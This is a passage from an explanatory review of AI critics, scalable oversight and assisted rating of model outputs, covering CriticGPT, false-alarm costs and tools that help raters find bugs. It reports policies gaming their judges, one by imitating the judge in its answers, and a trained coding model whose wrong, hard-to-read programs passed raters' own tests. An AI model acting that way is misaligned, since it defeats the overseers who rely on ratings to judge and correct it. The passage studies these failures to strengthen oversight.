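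Without a critic, the policy soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began adding remarks to its solutions that imitated the judge or an imaginary critic. Less than a third of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With the critic, the judge's verdicts remained accurate for much longer. The policy reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a policy rewarded directly from the correct answers. Its accuracy then stayed near the peak, while that of the policy trained without a critic declined. This stability matters more than the two-point difference in peak accuracy, because on a task with no answer key, developers would not know when to stop training. Some of the stability may reflect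 slower training, since the team trained the solver with a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch.

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. The team then penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Even with a limit, the trained critic rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and some of its objections were quibbles about the wording of the problem, but the solver still improved.

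In one preliminary result from Kenton and colleagues, the policy did no better with frozen critics, which did not learn during the run, than with no critic, and sometimes it did worse. This is less favourable to the CriticGPT approach, because a critic that OpenAI trains once and then gives to raters would also be frozen. The policy would keep changing, and it could drift towards mistakes that the critic had never learned to find.

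Arcadia Alignment's results seem to conflict with this, since a fixed critic was enough in its experiment. The amount of optimization pressure may explain the difference. Best-of-*n* selection can only choose among answers the model already gives, whereas thousands of training updates can produce new behaviour, such as impersonating the judge. If so, developers would have to keep retraining the critic as the policy changes. OpenAI took a small step in that direction by updating its critic during data collection, though it did so to obtain harder bugs.

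## How many false alarms is a caught error worth?

A critic that lists more problems catches more real flaws, but it also invents more flaws and nitpicks more. The number of false alarms worth accepting for one more caught error depends on how much harm the error would do, how long a person takes to check a comment, and how many of the answers are flawed. CriticGPT's developers built a search procedure that lets them choose the balance, but they did not know which setting would produce the best ratings.

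### Why longer critiques contain more of both

Throughout the CriticGPT project, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques containing more claims were more likely to mention a given bug. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. This is probably because a critic has more confidence in some comments than in others. If it reports only its high-confidence comments, most will be right, but it will leave out some real flaws. Adding the low-confidence comments brings in those flaws, along with many that do not exist.

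Adding critics has the same effect as lengthening one critique. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), extra model reviewers caught more of the key bugs and raised more false alarms. Having a model recheck the comments removed many false alarms but sometimes also removed comments about real bugs.

A better critic can still catch more errors with fewer false alarms. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI systems that review research papers. The most exhaustive system found 64% of a pooled list of critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviews, and about 3.6% of the flaws it reported were invented. Another system found fewer valid flaws and invented about 16.2% of those it reported. Both invention rates are probably underestimates, because the model that verified the flaws was biased toward accepting them.

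CriticGPT invented problems and made nitpicks much more often than people did. It did so less often than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still considered the rate quite high. The contractors' form asked whether each critique contained at least one nitpick and whether it contained at least one "fake problem", so their figures count a critique with one invented bug the same as a critique with four. Critiques with more comments therefore do worse on this measure even when their comments are just as reliable. If every comment had a 10% chance of being invented, 19% of two-comment critiques would contain an invention, as would 41% of five-comment critiques.

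Telling an invented problem from a real one can take specialist knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, CriticGPT's comments on a person's encryption code included a warning that the name used to import a library could clash with that of an older, insecure library. Another comment was that the code discarded the authentication tag, which would show whether someone had altered the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is invented but do not identify it. Discarding the tag is a real weakness. The comment about the name is more likely to be the invented one, because the library's standard package installs under the name the code uses, but a rater who did not know the library would have to look that up.

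Some apparent false alarms are real flaws that the gold label missed. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined mathematical proofs that annotators had marked correct but models had rejected. When the model was GPT-5 mini or stronger, most of these rejections pointed to critical errors that the annotators had overlooked, though many smaller models did reject sound proofs. Published false-alarm rates may therefore make strong critics look worse than they are. Planting flaws in a text does not solve this problem, because a comment on an unaltered passage may describe a flaw that was already there or an imaginary one, and only an expert can tell which, as *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) points out.

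### How Force Sampling Beam Search sets the length

Force Sampling Beam Search restored much of the coverage CriticGPT had lost in training. It makes the critic write longer critiques and then chooses among them. It relies on the critic's format, in which each comment follows a quoted passage.

1. The software adds the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to quote a passage and comment on it. The critic writes four different continuations.
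2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the software keeps the best two.
3. The software removes the end of each critique if it contains no quotation, then opens a new quotation. The critic continues each of the two critiques in four ways, which produces eight longer ones.
4. The software repeats the selection and extension twice more, which brings the total to 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
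5. From all 28, it picks the critique with the highest value of *reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages*.

The short critiques from the first round remain candidates until the end, so a higher length modifier makes the software more likely to pick a longer one. Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward-model score of 1.0, and another has four comments and a score of 0.7. With a modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, and the software picks the shorter critique. With a modifier of 0.2, the totals are 1.4 and 1.5, and it picks the longer one.

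McAleese and colleagues tried four modifiers, which gave critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages. Their standard version of CriticGPT used the modifier that gave four. Developers can change the modifier without retraining the critic.

The team plotted how comprehensive the critiques were against how well they avoided invented problems and nitpicks, using natural bugs that raters had already caught. Raising the modifier moved CriticGPT along a curve: its critiques became more comprehensive but included more unfounded or trivial complaints. The team also applied the search to ordinary ChatGPT, using the reward model trained on critiques. ChatGPT's critiques became more comprehensive but never reached the precise end of the curve.

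The teams of contractors and CriticGPT did better than any point on the models' curve. The modifier only rewards the number of comments, whereas a person can delete false comments and keep true ones. This filtering takes time, which the plot does not include.

### Putting a price on each comment

Trębacz and colleagues, who developed OpenAI's later code reviewer, give a formula for the value of showing someone a comment:

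*P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm*

The person spends effort checking a comment whether or not it is right. The last term covers any further damage from a false alarm, such as lost trust. Under this formula, even a true comment can have negative value. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook. Correcting the typo saves almost nothing, which is less than the effort of reading about it.

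The table below applies the formula to two invented critics. Each reviews 100 answers, 20 of them flawed, and flags those it classifies as flawed. Checking a flag carries a penalty of 10, and a false alarm adds a further 5.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers flagged | 16 | 12 |
| Sound answers flagged | 32 | 8 |
| Precision | 33% | 60% |
| Total cost of checking | 480 | 200 |
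| Total further cost of false alarms | 160 | 40 |
| Net value if a caught error saves 60 | 320 | **480** |
| Net value if a caught error saves 200 | **2,560** | 2,160 |

Critic B is the better choice when catching an error saves 60, and critic A is better when it saves 200. Critic A catches four more errors than critic B but raises 24 more false alarms, or six for each extra error. Checking the 28 additional flags costs 280 and the false alarms cost another 120, so critic A is the better choice only if catching each extra error saves more than 100.

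By the same formula, a single comment is worth showing if its chance of being right is greater than (checking cost + false-alarm cost) ÷ (cost saved + false-alarm cost). In the example, this cut-off is 23% if catching an error saves 60 and 7% if it saves 200. Of critic A's additional flags, 14% are right, so they are worth showing in the second case but not the first.

Faster checking makes a critic that raises many flags more attractive. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), an industrial study of tools that look for bugs without running the program, reviewers took about 10 minutes to check a warning, or about 3 with a model's explanation. If checking subtracts 3 instead of 10 in the example, critic A becomes slightly better even when a caught error saves only 60, by 656 to 620.

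Asking for explanations can produce more false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) had six models judge whether programs were correct. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, the models rejected 16.0% of correct programs, up from 10.6%. The share of buggy programs they accepted fell only from 1.0% to 0.8%, which could be chance. If 20 of every 100 programs are buggy, the longer prompt adds about four false alarms and catches almost no additional bugs. Developers might avoid the extra false alarms by asking for a verdict first and requesting an explanation only when the verdict is negative.

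The balance also shifts when flawed answers become rarer. Suppose only 5 of the 100 answers are flawed and each critic flags the same share of flawed and sound answers as before. Critic A now catches one more error than critic B but raises about 28 more false alarms, so catching that error has to save about 440 to be worth it. As a policy improves, developers may therefore need a more selective critic, unless the remaining flaws are much more harmful.

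These calculations all assume that a person who checks a false alarm recognises it as false, but that assumption can fail badly. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of scans as unremarkable without AI help, but only 23.3% when the AI had raised a false alarm. If a rater believes a false alarm, they lower the score of a sound answer, which does far more harm than wasting a few minutes.

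### Which balance suits training?

Trębacz and colleagues put precision first in the reviewer they built for programmers, accepting slightly lower recall, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. For the automated checks used to train code-writing models, they favour catching as many mistakes as possible and accept some false alarms, since nobody has to spend time reading them. These checks can also use extra information about the task, while a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the programmer intended.

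However, false alarms have a downside in training. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard against a single checker may learn to write in an overly cautious or stylised way, so they keep the reviewer that helps people separate from the checks used in training.

A critic that helps raters falls between these two cases. A person must read its comments, which favours precision, but their verdict then trains a policy, which may favour recall. Elasky and colleagues' argument about wrong approvals supports recall, as do Kenton and colleagues' gains from a critic that rarely conceded. But in both studies the judge was a model, and long lists of objections do not tire or bore a model.

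McAleese and colleagues say that the right balance for collecting ratings is not obvious. The ideal experiment would collect a separate set of assisted ratings at each setting and train a policy on each set. With their four length modifiers, that would mean four rounds of data collection and four policies, which they considered prohibitively expensive. Their standard setting of four quoted passages is therefore a reasonable middle choice, but no evidence shows that it produces the best ratings or policy. The "cost saved" in the formula is the hardest figure to estimate, because it depends on what a policy would have learned from an error that the rater missed.

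### What errors in critiques do to a trained model

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about which kind of bad critique harms training most. In its experiment on video captions, a model drafted a detailed description of a video, and a trained annotator explained what was wrong and how to fix it. The model then revised the caption, and a second person checked the result.

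The researchers used language models to damage the human critiques in three ways. They made some inaccurate by replacing a correct detail with a plausible false one or inserting a false point. They made others incomplete by deleting a correction. They made a third group unconstructive by removing the fix, so that "the man is wearing black, not white" became "the man is not wearing white". They then trained Qwen3-VL, an open model that processes video and text, on each version.

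| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Choosing the better caption | Critique score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, with a second person's check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Human, without that check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Made unconstructive | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Made incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Made inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro with the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
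| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro without the video | 10.9 | 44.5% | 21.1 |

The caption and critique scores measure how closely the model's wording matched a human-approved reference. Random guessing would score 50% in the middle column.

Inaccurate critiques did the most damage on all three measures. A model trained on them could no longer tell the better caption from the worse one, and it did little better than a model trained on critiques by a writer that had never seen the video. Missing corrections also did a lot of damage, but false statements may have caused part of it. When a critique made only one point, the researchers replaced it with a false statement that the caption was accurate.

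This result applies most directly to training a critic, and it does not measure how inaccurate critiques affect raters. Cen and colleagues trained their model to write critiques like the ones it was shown, so it learned the false claims directly. In RLHF with assisted raters, the policy receives only a score, and the rater can reject a false comment before scoring. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the view that training can tolerate an over-sensitive checker.

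### Do false alarms tire reviewers?

The formula gives every false alarm the same weight, but many false alarms in a row may also make people ignore the next true alarm. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) calls this the cry-wolf effect. Older experiments with other kinds of automation often found that false alarms harmed people's performance and trust more than misses did. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cautions that most of those experiments used difficult detection tasks. When people could easily see both kinds of mistake, the two had similar effects on trust.

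No published study appears to have measured this effect in people who rate AI answers. Some of the closest recent evidence comes from radiologists. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who had access to a tool that flags possible bleeding in the skull on CT scans. Only 18.5% thought false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable, and 33.8% said the extra time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. 30.8% said frequent false alerts made them second-guess their decisions.

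Only 3.1% of respondents said they trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first impression. This is a serious problem for any aid, because an aid can reveal a missed flaw only by disagreeing with the person who missed it. However, these are self-reports, and a radiologist who distrusts an alert may still look at the scan again.

Programmers have similar complaints about automated security scanners. More than two-thirds of the papers covered in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026), a literature review, reported false alarms as a recurring problem. For AI reviewers, results depend heavily on what is measured. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) found that people acted on 71% of AI review comments on GitHub (37,512 of 53,086), though less often on long ones. In a sample of discussions about unresolved comments,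 the most common explanations were that the suggestion was wrong or that the programmer had made the choice on purpose.

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) reported much lower figures. Between 0.9% and 19.2% of valid AI comments led to a change in the code, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of valid human comments. The two studies looked at different tools, and Cynthia and colleagues counted a comment as useful if someone marked its thread as resolved, which can be done without changing the code. Neither result shows whether false alarms tired the programmers.

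Evidence of people changing over time comes from a slightly different task, code review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. The reviewers may have become less careful, but the agents' code may also have improved, and the study did not measure its quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* also found rising approval, but not the expected decline in the language of the reviews. Both studies concern repeated reviewing in general, so they cannot show how much false alarms contribute to these changes.

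Developers have since reduced false alarms considerably. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the tool checks suspected bugs before showing them and that engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. That figure may leave out false findings that engineers ignored or believed. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that, during testing of its security scanner, false-positive rates fell by more than half and findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90%.

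The false alarms that remain may be harder to recognise. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and Shuggi, 2026), 801 people reviewed pairs of faces that recognition software had wrongly matched. They caught fewer of the errors made at stricter security settings, probably because only very similar faces pass a strict test. If the same is true of critics, halving the false alarms will reduce their harm by less than half.

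## Does running the code protect a rater?

Running a program protects a rater from errors that appear on the inputs the rater tries. This protection can weaken when the model that wrote the program was trained to pass similar tests. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters who could write and run their own tests approved about 30% of the model's wrong programs before such training and 48% after it. Critics have disputed how realistic the training was, but nobody has rerun the experiment with human raters. Raters have done better in studies where software chose revealing inputs for them.

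### What a test run can show

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that reports whether two separate entries in a list add up to a target. The policy's function consists of one line:

`return any(target - n in nums for n in nums)`

For each number *n*, the line checks whether the list contains the number needed to complete the sum. A rater might try these inputs.

| List | Target | Right answer | Program's answer |
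|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 5 | True | True |
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | False | False |
| (empty) | 4 | False | False |
| 2, 5 | 4 | False | **True** |

The program passes the first three tests, which are the obvious ones: a list with a matching pair, a list without one, and an empty list. It fails the fourth because it takes the 2, looks for another 2 to make 4, and finds the same entry again. The bug appears only when the list contains half the target exactly once and has no real pair. A tool that measures how much of the code the tests run would not warn the rater, because the first test already runs the whole line.

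Even a good set of small tests would miss some faults. This program searches the list again for every number in it, so doubling the length of the list can roughly quadruple the running time, but nobody would notice that with three numbers. Security flaws are harder still to find by testing, because they often appear only on inputs that an attacker would choose. For example, the unsafe path check that OpenAI used to illustrate CriticGPT works correctly on ordinary file names. Readability doesn't affect the output, so a rater can judge it only by reading the code.

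The rater also has to know the right answer for each input. That is easy for a list of two numbers, but on a hard problem it may take nearly as much work as writing the program. Access to a code runner therefore doesn't guarantee a good review. The contractors in the CriticGPT study had one and still missed many hidden bugs.

### Training a policy to pass easy tests

Wen and colleagues used problems from APPS, a benchmark of programming-contest questions with an average of 34 tests each. They counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. In a pilot study, they found that raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. They therefore trained a coding model with seven billion parameters by rewarding it whenever its program passed the problem's two easiest tests, which were the two that the most programs from the original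 model passed.

The team used this reward in place of a reward model because it had too few human verdicts on programs to train one. The substitute was reasonable, since its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another. The correlation for the full set of tests was only 0.49, so the two easy tests predicted raters' approval better than actual correctness did.

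The raters were ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. The team had hired twenty people and dropped those who cheated or were careless in a trial round. Raters had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. They did not know whether a program came from the original or the trained model, and they earned the most when they were correct and fully confident.

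| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that raters approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Verdicts that were wrong, on all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The first row covers only problems that both models got wrong, so the trained model did not benefit from easier problems. Raters' overall approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share of correct programs barely changed. A developer who relied on these ratings would have concluded that training had greatly improved the model.

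Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs, so they were not putting in less effort. They also seemed to sense that the problems were difficult, since most of the additional wrong approvals came with 75% confidence rather than 100%.

Nine of the ten raters made more errors on the trained model's programs. With so few raters, the result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049), and the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Testing became less reliable after training, but because no group judged programs without running them, the experiment cannot show whether raters would have done better or worse by only reading the code.

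### Why the raters' tests passed

The main reason is that training rewarded any program that passed two easy tests, whether or not it solved the problem, and the raters then wrote easy tests of their own. The raters' tests were not used in training, but they resembled the ones the model had learned to pass. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests a rater wrote, whereas those from the original model typically failed the first.

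In one case, a rater approved the worse of two programs because it passed every test the rater wrote. That program, from the trained model, passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them but failed the rater's first test.

The trained model's code was also harder to read. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled branches and loops. When the original model put its faulty logic in a clearly named function, raters could often find the mistake by reading. They gave up following the logic of the trained model's code and relied on tests, which the program passed.

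Training also removed some common warning signs. Raters often began by looking for code that might fail in extreme cases, such as a line that reads beyond the end of a list. In one problem, the program had to decide whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The original model's program looked up earlier customers' banknotes without checking that there were any earlier customers, and the rater soon rejected it. The trained model's program was also wrong but had no such line. It passed all five tests the rater wrote, and the rater approved it.

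Wen and colleagues based these explanations on raters' comments and measurements of the code. They did not test each cause separately, for example by rewriting the trained model's programs more clearly and checking whether raters then caught the bugs. So there is direct evidence that the programs passed raters' tests, but it is uncertain how much poor readability contributed to raters missing the bugs.

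The team also trained a version of the policy that earned reward only by passing all of the benchmark's tests. That version solved more problems, and raters' wrong approvals rose much less than with the two-test reward. This supports the view that the weak reward caused most of the damage, although the comparison used a smaller sample of 160 problems.

### Could cut-off prompts explain the result?

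In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that faults in the training set-up make the original findings unreliable. They accept that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute the claim that the experiment used a standard, innocuous version of RLHF.

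For the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that the training software cut off prompts after 384 tokens, which removed part of the problem description in roughly a third of cases. It also limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. That limit would favor dense code, since a program that is cut off will fail its tests. It could therefore explain some of the unreadable code even if the policy had no tendency to exploit raters.

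The critics' strongest evidence concerns the other half of the study, in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The reward model received none of the story, and the policy received so little of it that the critics estimate 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. A policy in that position can raise its score only by sounding convincing. When the critics gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy model and revised the prompts, training raised accuracy to more than 70%, and the policy no longer gained reward while losing accuracy.

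They did not repeat this for programming, where they checked only the original model's accuracy and the lengths of prompts and sample solutions. They did not rerun the human study for either task. In an online discussion of the critique, they said they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-offs accounted for most of the effect on programming.

The original researchers replied in the same discussion. They said that popular training software commonly cuts off long text, and that many companies cannot afford to train on very long inputs. They said they had deliberately built flaws into the rewards to imitate raters who lack the time to read a whole story or write thorough tests. They pointed out that they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for deception. They stood by their conclusion but accepted that people might disagree about where to draw the line between intended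 and unintended deception.

This reply is more convincing for the two easy tests than for the cut-off prompts. The paper describes the two-test reward and bases it on what raters did in the pilot. It does not mention the cut-offs. They also do not imitate a human weakness, since even hurried raters still have the full problem description.

The human result on programming still holds in a narrower form. Ten people who could run code approved more wrong programs from this trained policy, whatever made its code dense. The length limits are also unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the version trained on all the tests had the same limits, which seems likely, they alone cannot explain why it misled raters so much less. But the experiment no longer supports an estimate of how much ordinary RLHF would mislead raters, particularly with current models, which are far more capable than the small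 one in the study.

### Do people judge better after seeing a program run?

Running a program that has visual output gives a rater information that is very hard to get from the code. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where a visitor asks for a program and two anonymous models each write one. The site runs both programs and shows the results side by side. The visitor can click through them, edit the code and then vote. When someone asked for a photo gallery, both models' code looked reasonable, but only one of the pages worked well.

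Over five months in 2025, the site collected more than 14,000 conversations, about 4,700 of which had usable votes. To check the votes, the researchers had two experienced programmers rejudge 470 of the comparisons. The programmers had to run all the code and had up to ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%. They agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, so visitors agreed with the programmers about as often as the programmers agreed with each other.

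That is a good result for a public website, but it measures agreement, not correctness. The experts also judged the programs by running them, so they may have missed the same hidden faults as the visitors. No group voted without running the code, so we can't tell from the study how much running it helped. Of the recorded sessions with a running program, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less. That may be long enough to see that a page is broken, but it leaves little time to try unusual inputs.

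Seeing the output also made model judges agree more with visitors' votes. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and 13 of the 15 models tested improved. The visitors had based their votes on the same output, which weakens this evidence. A model that sees what the visitors saw should predict their votes better even if the visitors were wrong.

A smaller experiment shows how people can make mistakes when checking code even if they can run it. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people AI-written solutions to check. Nine could run the code by pressing a button. The other eight had an editor that ran it continuously and showed each variable's value beside the line that produced it.

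One task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string, taking the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the five suggested programs was correct. Three people in the button group accepted a program that handled ties wrongly. One had never run it. The other two had run only one suggestion on the example supplied. That example contained a tie, so the output was wrong, but they did not notice. One also trusted an incorrect comment in the code that it resolved ties alphabetically.

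Nobody with the continuous display made this mistake. Three people failed another task when they ran out of time before they had finished checking, and all three were also in the button group. The groups were too small for either difference to be statistically significant (*p* = 0.206 for each task). Still, the mistakes suggest that a rater needs help choosing an input that reveals the error and noticing that the output is wrong.

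### Choosing the inputs for the rater

Software can find revealing inputs by comparing several programs written for the same request. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them is wrong or the request was ambiguous. For the pair-finding function above, a program that compared only separate entries would return False for the list 2, 5 and the target 4, but the faulty program returns True. The software could show the rater that input and ask which output is right, so the rater wouldn't need to read either program.

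Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to SQL, the language for querying databases, in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*. Zhong also co-authored the study of misled raters. One example is a request for the first names of students who own both a cat and a dog. A faulty query lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then keeps those in both lists. The query looks right even to an expert. But if Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat, it returns "Alice", although neither student owns both. Anyone who sees those two records can tell the output is wrong.

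The method works as follows.

1. OpenAI's early coding model Codex writes many queries for a request. The software merges queries that behave alike, keeps the 16 most common kinds and gives each a starting probability based on how often it appeared.
2. The software generates large random databases and looks for one on which the likely queries give different results.
3. It removes records at random while trying to preserve those differences, until the database has no more than 30 records.
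4. A person sees the request, the small database and the possible outputs, and picks the correct output.
5. The software raises the probability of the queries that produce the chosen output. It then asks another question if it is still unsure.

The last step uses Bayes' rule to make each query's new probability proportional to its old probability times the chance that the person would give this answer if the query were right. Suppose the software gives query A a probability of 60% and query B 40%, and people pick the correct one of two outputs 85% of the time. If the person picks B's output, B's probability rises to (0.4 × 0.85) ÷ (0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.15), or about 79%. The software does not discard A, because the person may have made a mistake.

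Eleven university students with no computer science degree or SQL experience used the system on 240 requests. They picked the right output 72% of the time. The system combined their answers with Codex's probabilities and chose a correct query for 75% of requests, compared with 59% for Codex's first choice. The database experts who originally wrote queries for these requests also scored 75%. The system chose a correct query for only 47% of the hardest requests, partly because Codex's list often contained no correct query.

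Two of the researchers had set the gold labels using the same interface, so they might also have missed any flaw it could not reveal, though the creator of the original dataset endorsed their corrections to the experts' queries. Because the method compares only outputs, it also cannot tell an efficient or readable query from a poor one with the same results, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) developed a similar system for Python, TiCoder, in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*. A model writes both the candidate programs and the tests. TiCoder scores each test by counting the programs that pass and the programs that fail, then dividing the smaller count by the larger. With five programs, a test that two pass and three fail scores 2 ÷ 3, while a test that all five pass scores 0 because it cannot separate them. TiCoder shows the highest-scoring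 test first, since either answer from the user will rule out many programs.

In TiCoder's user study, 15 programmers each did three tasks in which they decided which of five suggested programs, if any, was correct. They could run the code in every condition. Without TiCoder, they were right 40% of the time. With TiCoder, they first said whether two suggested tests should pass, and it removed the programs that contradicted their answers. They were then right 84% of the time (*p* = 0.001), reported less mental effort, and took no longer.

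The researchers made sure that each test would catch one or two of the wrong programs, so the study shows the benefit of good tests rather than of any tests a model might suggest. People also had fewer programs left to choose from. Still, the improvement is large for a short task, and it came from the choice of tests, since everyone could already run the code.

In a third condition, participants had to supply the correct output themselves, and their accuracy was 64%, not significantly better than without help. In one test, the correct output was the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the suggested answer, 0, correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to work out the answer wrote 3. A mistake like this makes TiCoder remove every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting people skip a test when they are unsure. In *Intent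 Formalization* (2026), a later account of the system, users can also answer that the result is undefined.

Both systems help a person choose among several programs, but a rater often has to judge just one. A developer could adapt the systems by sampling other programs for the same problem and showing the rater inputs on which their outputs differ from those of the answer under review. These inputs would change with each answer and could go beyond the simple cases people think of first, so they might be harder for a policy to anticipate than raters' own tests.

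The comparison fails when all the programs share a bug, because no input will make their outputs differ. Training could make this more likely by teaching the policy the same shortcut for a whole class of problems. Including programs from a different model, or from the policy before training, would offer some protection. Neither study tested its method on a policy that training had made better at passing raters' tests.

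## What changes when the critic can run code and read the whole project?

A developer can let the critic run the code and report the problems it finds, instead of having it help a rater choose tests. OpenAI did this with its successor to CriticGPT, a code reviewer described in December 2025 that can also open any file in the project. In OpenAI's evaluation, the reviewer caught more of the serious bugs with this access and raised fewer false alarms. Tests from 2026 show that newer reviewers find most known bugs in open-source projects but still approve many faulty changes. There is much less evidence on whether people who use these tools miss fewer bugs.

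### From one block of code to a repository

CriticGPT reviewed a single block of code, whereas professional programmers mostly review changes to an existing project. A repository stores the project's files and their history. To propose a change, a programmer opens a pull request, which lists the lines to add or remove, and asks colleagues to approve it.

Suppose a programmer edits a function that looks up customers, so that it returns an empty result for an unknown customer instead of stopping with an error. The changed lines look fine, but the billing page may use the result without checking it and crash. A reviewer that sees only those lines must either ignore this risk or warn about a problem that may not exist. A reviewer with the whole repository can find every place that uses the function and run the billing page with an unknown customer. If the page crashes, the reviewer can give a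 person an input that reproduces the bug. If every page handles the empty result, it can drop the comment. Access to the project can therefore improve both recall and precision, whereas CriticGPT's length modifier raised one while lowering the other.

Trębacz and colleagues asked experienced engineers to judge comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many high-impact problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI trained specifically for code review, made even fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. The team added repository access and code execution together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

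The dedicated training favoured precision, but users can shift the balance with written instructions that range from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to reporting as many as possible.

The engineers' verdicts are not fully reliable as ground truth. In a talk on the project, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code was not their own. Trębacz had the same difficulty with familiar code, and more than once dismissed a comment as wrong before finding, after an hour's work, that it was right. A claim about a whole project can depend on many files, so it may be much harder to check than a claim about one line, unless the reviewer also supplies an input that makes the program fail.

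### What the deployment figures measure

By October 2025, OpenAI's tool was reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as OpenAI's own. Trębacz and colleagues reported several figures from this use.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 36% | Pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that received comments from the reviewer |
| 46% | Comments on those pull requests that led the author to change the code |
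| 53% | Comments on human-written pull requests that led the author to change the code |
| Over 80% | Reactions to comments that were positive |

A code change after a comment is weak evidence that the comment was right. Authors may make a harmless edit because it takes less effort than working out whether the comment is correct. They often used Codex to make the change, so the same model could write the comment and make the edit with little human thought. Authors may also ignore a correct comment because they misunderstand it or plan to deal with it later. The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that the reviewer is less accurate on model-written code, or that people are less willing to revise code they did not write.

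In the industrial study *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers marked 73.8% of automated comments as resolved, but most of those surveyed saw only a minor improvement in code quality. Positive reactions to comments are similarly weak evidence of better code, and they come only from people who chose to react.

None of the four figures counts bugs that the reviewer missed. OpenAI also said that fewer approved changes later needed bug fixes, which is closer to the outcome that matters. But it gave no numbers, and the models writing the code may have improved over the same period.

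### Does more computing help?

Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computing the reviewer could use. They tested it on problems in OpenAI's own code that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the computing Codex had used to write a change, the reviewer found a large share of the known severe problems. More computing mainly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence a better guide to whether it was right.

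The reviewer found more of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. The team suggested that model-written code may be harder to verify. Another possible reason is that the reviewer and the code writer are the same underlying model, so they may overlook the same things.

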